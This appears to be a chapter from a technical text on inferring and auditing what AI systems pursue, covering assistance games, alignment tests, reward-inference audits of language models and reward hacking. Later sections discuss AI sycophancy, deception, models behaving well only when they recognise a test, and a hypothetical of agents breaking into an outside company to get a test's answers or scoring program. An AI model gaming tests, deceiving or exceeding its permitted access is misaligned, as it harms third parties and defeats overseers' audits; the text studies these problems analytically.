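Suppose keeping off the grass takes the robot two extra steps, each worth −1, and the robot doesn't know whether Alice minds damage to the grass, which she would put at 5 if she did. With β at 1, she would include a grass penalty in the reward function with probability 0.95 if she minds and 0.12 if she doesn't. If the robot starts from even odds, seeing the penalty raises the probability that she minds to 0.89. The robot learns nothing about lava, because there was none in the environment she had in mind, and a reward function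 that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour there. If the robot initially gave a 10 per cent chance to lava carrying a penalty of 100, it still does, and the expected loss of 10 outweighs a short detour.

The exact calculation requires planning a route for every function Alice might have written. As a shortcut, the robot can work out how it would behave in her environment under the function she did write, then treat that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined such approximations with cautious planning in simulated grids. Their robots avoided lava even when they had no lava detector and had to rely on raw sensor readings.

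The same caution could be a nuisance, because the robot would have learned no more about a new gravel path than about lava. It would have to ask about the path or risk avoiding harmless ground for ever.

### Building a house without the plans

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, typically with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plans tries to help. Each correct block earns one point and each wrong block loses one.

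A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network predicts the finished house, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search program then uses both predictions to choose a move.

The assistant also needed a model of a human player to practise with. Models that assumed nearly optimal building predicted real players badly and built much too fast. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. With this model as its partner, the trained assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the partner's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3 per cent and reduced the partner's actions by about four.

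In a study with real players, each participant built the same house repeatedly, alone and with different helpers in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When players broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed the others itself, which impressed them. It was treating a correction as evidence about the goal, and the off-switch game relies on the same behaviour. However, no player tried to switch the assistant off. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with an assistant trained by full RLHF, which would have been hard to adapt to the game.

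They suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the moves. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, instead add the reasoning while the model is in use. Their assistant lists what the user might mean, simulates her answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble. In a household planning test, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

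Asking is less useful when mistakes are easy to undo. If the owner could cancel the holiday for a fee of 1, booking first would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1, or 5.6. Asking first would be worth 5.5 if answering took her half a unit of effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their assistant asked fewer questions when users could easily correct it. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt well, and asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

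Theory has advanced too, but the results depend on strong conditions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for repeated games that approach at least 63 per cent of the best achievable total, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share. Both the person and the assistant have to follow an algorithm. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which one action can reveal the goal, if the person chooses it to be informative and the robot interprets it that way.

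The Minecraft players could see a blueprint of the house they were supposed to build, but few people know what they want from life that precisely. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that assistance games require a true, identifiable objective, while people's goals change and may not be identifiable. They propose that a machine protect people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without trying to infer which ones they have. Such an assistant might hold off on booking the non-refundable holiday because the trip would use up money that its owner could spend in other ways. The assistant would still need a model of how people pursue their goals, and if that model overestimated her ability to earn the money back, the assistant might book the trip anyway.

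## Auditing what a language model has learned to pursue

Before an owner lets an assistant spend her money, she may want to know what it is trying to achieve. She can apply preference inference to the assistant instead of a person, using its actions as evidence about its objective. She can then compare that objective with her own preferences.

### When the likelier favourite is the worse choice

To measure divergence by regret, an observer needs the person's reward function, and rarely knows it for certain. The observer can instead average the regret over the posterior:

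$$D(a) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid \text{data}}\Big[\max_{a'} R(a') - R(a)\Big]$$

Here a is the machine's action and R is a reward function the person might have.

Suppose an assistant orders dinner for a new user. With probability 0.7, she would enjoy satay two units more than plain noodles. Otherwise, she has a peanut allergy and the satay would make her ill, so the noodles are better by ten units. The expected regret is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for ordering satay and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for ordering noodles. Noodles are therefore the better choice, even though she probably prefers satay. Satay would be better only if the chance of an allergy were below one in six.

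An auditor shouldn't expect a score of zero. Even the noodles, the better order, have an expected regret of 1.4 because nobody has asked her about peanuts, so only the extra 1.6 counts against an assistant that orders satay. The score also depends on what the auditor knows. If the assistant saw her eating peanut butter yesterday and the auditor didn't, a sensible order of satay will look like divergence.

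A single dinner order is weak evidence of what an AI assistant will order next week. The assistant may have ignored the user's allergy, or it may favour a restaurant that pays commission, and these explanations predict different future orders. To tell them apart, an auditor has to work out what the assistant is pursuing.

### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the shortest test that would show whether a robot's behaviour suits a person, much as a driving test does for a learner. They call a robot aligned to within ε if its regret is at most ε from every starting situation s:

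$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \epsilon$$

V* is the most reward obtainable in a given situation under the person's reward function R, and V^π is the reward the robot collects there. The robot fails if it does badly in even one situation.

The robot doesn't need to have the same reward function as the person. In one of Brown and colleagues' grids, the person gives 50 to reaching the goal, −1 to each square of ground and −50 to each square of water. Dividing all three numbers by ten would leave every best route unchanged. Ng and Russell had already described the set of reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal, but that set is too broad for a test because it includes the all-zero function, under which any behaviour is optimal. Brown and colleagues therefore keep only the functions whose optimal policies are all optimal under the person's function too.

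If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a tester can use a few comparisons to check whether a robot's preferences match a person's. Suppose a dry route to the goal crosses five squares of ground, and a wet route crosses two of ground and one of water. A person who gives −1 to ground and −50 to water prefers the dry route, at −5 against −52. A robot that gives −1 to ground and −10 to water agrees with her, at −5 against −12. A robot that gives −1 to ground and −2 to water fails because it prefers the wet route, at −4 against −5. Many comparisons rule out the same weights, so after removing the duplicates, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions for their grid. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more ground, and the other checks that it prefers ground to water.

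The guarantee holds if the robot acts optimally for some reward function built from the same features as the person's, and answers according to that function. A tester who can only watch the robot's actions cannot verify exact alignment, because a robot that chose well once may choose differently the next time. But a test that picked the most informative situations was almost always right in randomly generated grids.

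Most people can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's comparisons of driving manoeuvres, leaving out pairs that seemed almost equally good. With a simulated person, one test was perfectly accurate using six of the 100 comparisons collected. In a pilot with real people's answers, accuracy was 72 per cent.

They also proved that a tester who can design any environment, and see everything the robot would do there, needs only two environments. A robot that passes in both is aligned to within ε in every environment with the same states and the same reward function for the person. The test generalises this far because the proof assumes that the robot is perfectly rational. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, and nobody has a complete list of the features it responds to.

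### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a language model's objective and how uncertain that estimate is, instead of using a pass mark. To have a known objective to check the estimate against, they first used RLHF to train several small models to continue provocative prompts politely, with rewards from a classifier that scores text for toxicity.

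The auditing program then saw pairs of short texts. In each pair, the trained model and the original model had continued the same prompt. The program describes a text o by a list of numbers, φ(o), taken from the language model's internal activity, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers with unknown weights θ. It begins with a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. It then treats the trained model's text, o⁺, as preferred to the original's, o⁻, and updates the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula:

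$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_i \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\theta\cdot\big[\phi(o_i^+)-\phi(o_i^-)\big]\Big)$$

𝒟 is the set of pairs, and α is a fixed number that does the same job as β.

Suppose insults and exclamation marks always decrease together in the trained model's texts. An objective that penalises only insults then explains the pairs as well as one that penalises only exclamation marks, so the posterior over objectives stays wide. A few polite texts with many exclamation marks would narrow it.

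**Narrowing the posterior.** The program splits the pairs into five equal rounds and starts each round from the previous round's posterior. Bou and colleagues track the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which falls as the range of plausible weights shrinks. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, it was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a version with a single round. If there were 2,000 weights, for example, each one's variance would typically be only about 30 per cent smaller with five rounds than with one, though Bou and colleagues call the improvement dramatic.

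The cause of the difference is also unclear. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives in one batch or five, so the difference must come from extra data or from the program's approximations. Bou and colleagues don't say whether the single round used as many pairs as the five together. One approximation gives each weight a separate spread, which can't represent a trade-off like the one between insults and exclamation marks and tends to make the posterior too narrow. Even a correctly calculated posterior can be narrow and wrong, as it was for the café observer who didn't know about the default.

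The next table shows how often the inferred reward identified the trained model's text in a pair, and how often it ranked a randomly chosen good text above a bad one. Guessing would score 50 per cent on both. The helpfulness task used the same method with a different known reward.

| Task and model | Identifies the trained model's text | Ranks a good text above a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | 75.2% | 83% |
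| Toxicity, 8 billion parameters | 77.3% | 92% |
| Helpfulness, 1 billion parameters | 72.5% | 70% |
| Helpfulness, 8 billion parameters | 72.9% | 70% |

The larger model made toxicity easier to recover but hardly helped with helpfulness, which is closer to what developers want from a chatbot.

**Warnings on unfamiliar prompts.** An auditor also needs to know where the estimate stops being reliable. Suppose the program gives each text in a pair a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If every plausible set of weights gives 50 per cent, the texts are equally good. If half of the sets give the first text a 90 per cent chance and half give it 10 per cent, the model's objective is still uncertain. The total uncertainty is one bit in both cases, but in the second, 0.53 of that bit comes from uncertainty about the objective.

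Bou and colleagues tested the warning by adding irrelevant keywords to some prompts, then ranking the resulting texts by how much the plausible rewards varied. A text from an altered prompt ranked above one from an ordinary prompt 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Ranking by toxicity did little better than chance. The variation also correlated with a text's distance from the training data, with a coefficient of 0.989.

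That correlation is less impressive than it looks. When the reward is a weighted sum, any uncertainty about the weights is multiplied by the size of the features, so a text with unusual features automatically gets a wide range of plausible rewards. The program detects unusual text well, but it would not flag an ordinary-looking prompt on which the model pursued something else.

**Retraining as a check.** The best evidence comes from using the inferred reward to train a fresh copy of the original model. If the reward is right, the copy should behave like the model under audit. The copy trained with the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Copies trained with the rewards from later rounds wrote fluently and became about as polite as a copy trained with the real classifier. Accuracy on pairs might not have revealed the problem, since it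 was 76.0 per cent with one round and 75.2 per cent with five.

Bou and colleagues knew what to look for, because they had trained the models towards one simple objective. They acknowledge that a weighted sum may be too crude for more complex behaviour. The method also finds only what training changed, because it compares a model with its earlier version. If both versions flatter their users, for example, the pairs won't reveal it.

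### Learning from hard cases and finding the cheats

Any objective that penalises insults can explain most pairs of texts, so the same research group concentrated on the pairs that are harder to explain. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) adds a second component to the reward and trains it only on pairs that the current estimate gets wrong or scores almost equally. For these pairs, the method requires a larger gap between the scores or otherwise gives mistakes more weight.

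Patel and colleagues prove that stricter constraints leave fewer possible reward functions. This is true of any extra constraint, and the correct function may not be among those left. For example, if two texts are equally toxic, requiring a gap between their rewards rules out the correct function.

The results are mixed for the same reason. On the model Pythia-410M, the version that finds difficult pairs by itself raised the F1 score for classifying texts from 0.760 to 0.802. But it was further from the true reward than the ordinary method, with a distance of 0.822 compared with 0.709. Patel and colleagues write that this version had the lowest error, but their table contradicts this. The lowest distance, 0.628, came from a version that also used correct toxicity labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't have.

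In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) work with a larger model and try to explain the reward as well as recover it. For each prompt, their program compares one answer from the trained model with four from the original, and learns to score the trained model's answer highest. It then breaks each score into contributions from separate features. If a long answer scores 3 points, for example, the breakdown might show that 1.2 came from answering the question and 1.8 from restating it.

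The program is meant to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. It flags features that contribute unusually heavily to known examples. For a model biased towards long answers, it found 22 such features, including padding, restatement and needless caveats. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged features ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86 to 91 per cent of the time. When Beigi and colleagues penalised the features in further training, the share of harmless requests that a model refused fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, and it still refused about as many harmful ones.

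The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. A developer who knows that a model pads its answers can use the method to find out how, but it may miss kinds of cheating that nobody has thought of.

| Audit | Models | Known objective | Agreement | Copy trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues | Seven, up to 8 billion parameters | Low toxicity or helpfulness | Identifies the trained model's text in 73–77% of pairs (Llama models) | About as polite as with the true reward |
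| Patel and colleagues | Four, up to 410 million parameters | Low toxicity | F1 of 0.80 (Pythia-410M) | 6% of texts toxic, against 4% with the true reward and 9% with ordinary inference |
| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Five reward models | Same choice as the true reward in 84–88% of pairs | Wins 46–49% of comparisons with the audited model |

The scores measure different things, so they can't show which method is best. Beigi and colleagues claim in their introduction that the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher in every test, but their results range from 0.81 to 0.89. All the models are small by the standards of 2026, and in every case the researchers had the true objective to compare with.

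### A choice that nobody made

These audits use a formula for human choice, but no language model compared the trained model's text with the original model's.

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be justified in another way. Suppose training made one answer three times as probable and another half as probable. An observer who knows that the original and trained versions each wrote one of the answers should put the odds that the trained version wrote the first at 3 to 0.5, a probability of 86 per cent. The formula gives the same figure if an answer's reward is the logarithm of the change in its probability. If training maximised a reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and fully succeeded, that logarithm is the reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. In this respect, the softmax rule is better justified for language models than for people.

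However, the calculation produces a reward for any two versions of a model. If the second version were just the first with random noise added to its parameters, an auditor could still calculate which answers had become more probable and call the result an objective. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the model is pursuing anything.

The audits also assume that a model behaves the same way during an audit as it does at other times. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with the wrong aims might behave well in a test because doing so serves those aims.

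More testing may not rule out a harmful aim if the model can recognise tests. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a model has a harmful aim, and expects such a model to misbehave on 5 per cent of prompts. If the model behaves well on 100 prompts, the probability falls to 0.0007. Now suppose there is an even chance that a model with a harmful aim would recognise the test and behave well throughout. The same 100 prompts then lower the probability only to 0.053, and a million more would barely change it. To reduce it much further, the auditor needs prompts that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence from inside the model.

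### Wrong beliefs instead of wrong aims

A machine can also act against people's preferences because it is mistaken about the world. The food-truck program inferred beliefs and desires together for this reason, but the audits of language models infer only a reward.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, show mathematically how a false belief can sustain sycophancy. Their agent wants approval and can either agree with the user or give an honest correction. It assumes that people value one or the other. If it thinks agreement wins approval with probability θ, it thinks honesty does so with probability 1 − θ. It can't represent people who like both. After a lot of experience, it settles on the value that fits best:

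$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

Here π is the share of its answers that agree with the user, and p_S and p_H are the true chances that agreement and honesty win approval.

Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of agreeable answers and 80 per cent of honest ones. An agent that always agrees observes 60 per cent approval, infers that honesty would get only 40 per cent, and keeps agreeing. Each of its answers has a regret of 0.2, measured in approval. Making honesty more popular doesn't help, because the agent never tries it. An agent that starts out honest stays honest, because it observes 80 per cent approval and infers that agreement would get 20 per cent.

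If users approve of fewer than half of the honest answers and fewer than half of the agreeable ones, the agent keeps switching between the two, because trying either kind makes the other look better. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last when users approve of most honest answers and disapprove of most agreeable ones. For an agent without the false assumption, it would be enough for users to approve of honest answers slightly more often than agreeable ones.

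The agreeable agent values approval and is wrong about how to get it, but an auditor who inferred a reward from its answers would conclude that it values agreement. The remedy also differs, because the agent's belief needs to change rather than its reward. In this example, requiring the agent to be honest in more than a quarter of its answers would give it enough evidence to believe that honesty is the better way to get approval.

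Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to deception. Suppose honesty is worth 5 to an agent, successful deception 10, and getting caught −40. If the true risk of getting caught is 20 per cent, deception is worth 0 on average. But an agent that can't conceive of a risk above 5 per cent values deception at 7.5, and 5 per cent remains its best estimate however often people catch it. Xu and colleagues conclude that deception depends on the range of beliefs open to an agent, not the size of the penalty. By their own formula, though, a large enough penalty would deter the agent. If getting caught were worth −100, honesty would be the better choice even at a 5 per cent risk.

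The assumption that the agent can't separate honesty from agreement is weak, because a language model can easily describe a user who appreciates both. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't depend on such a belief either. If an occasional honest answer wins more approval, training directly makes that answer more likely. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the patterns they predicted. Such patterns would support their explanation, but they wouldn't show that the models hold this belief.

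### Reading the map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues studied both a model's behaviour and its internal workings to separate its beliefs from its aims. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the mistakes came from the difficulty of the route.

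When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, though an observer using inverse planning might conclude that it likes keys. Either would explain the behaviour, but a liking for keys might also affect what the model does outside game-like settings, where the learned association might not apply.

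Arghal and colleagues next trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, the map it seemed to be using. The reconstructions were right about roughly 70 per cent of squares and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, ranging from 88.4 per cent in fairly open grids to 37.4 per cent in mazes.

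Many of the model's errors therefore look like sensible moves on an inaccurate map. But there are only four possible moves, so some of the matches must be due to chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the reconstructed maps slightly less well than the real ones (82.5 per cent against about 87), so the reconstructions did not fully capture what the model was using. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to move the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They describe the causal link between these internal maps and the model's actions as an open question.

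The timing of an audit also matters. Before the model reasoned about its next move, the network could reconstruct about 75 per cent of the map, but afterwards only 60 per cent. Over the same period, accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. An auditor who looked only after the reasoning would learn more about the model's next move but less about the reasons for it.

An auditor who sees only behaviour can infer less. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that an observer's ability to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour is strictly limited when the agent's beliefs about the world are wrong or when conditions change. Suppose two robots always walk round puddles, one because it dislikes getting wet and the other because it wrongly believes that water will destroy its motor. If an engineer convinces both that they are waterproof, the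 mistaken robot will start wading and the other won't. An auditor who had recorded only their earlier walks couldn't have predicted which robot would change, because both had behaved the same way.

Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can design the environments and knows that the agent sees everything and always acts optimally. Brown and colleagues' two-environment test relies on similar conditions. Arghal and colleagues think language model agents are unlikely to meet them.

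### Two motives for one break-in

Motives can be as hard to infer as beliefs. Suppose a developer tests a group of AI agents for hacking skills, and the agents break into an outside company that stores the test's answers and scoring program. They may have wanted to understand how the scoring worked, even though the more obvious explanation is that they wanted to cheat by stealing the answers.

The break-in alone doesn't show which motive the agents had, because either could have led to it. An investigator has to look at what else the agents did and wrote. She might start with odds of four to one in favour of the obvious motive, stealing answers, then find messages that agents interested in the scoring would be ten times as likely to write. The odds would then be ten to four in favour of the scoring, a probability of 0.71. That estimate depends on how faithfully the messages reflect the agents'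 motives.

The two motives may also serve the same end, since an agent could steal the answers or study the scoring to get a higher score. The difference still matters for preventing another attack. If a developer assumed that the agents wanted answers and put those out of reach, agents that wanted to understand the scoring would have just as much reason to break in again.

We can see without knowing their motive that such agents have diverged from what people want. If the company never agreed to take part in the test, the attack has high regret under any plausible account of the company's preferences.
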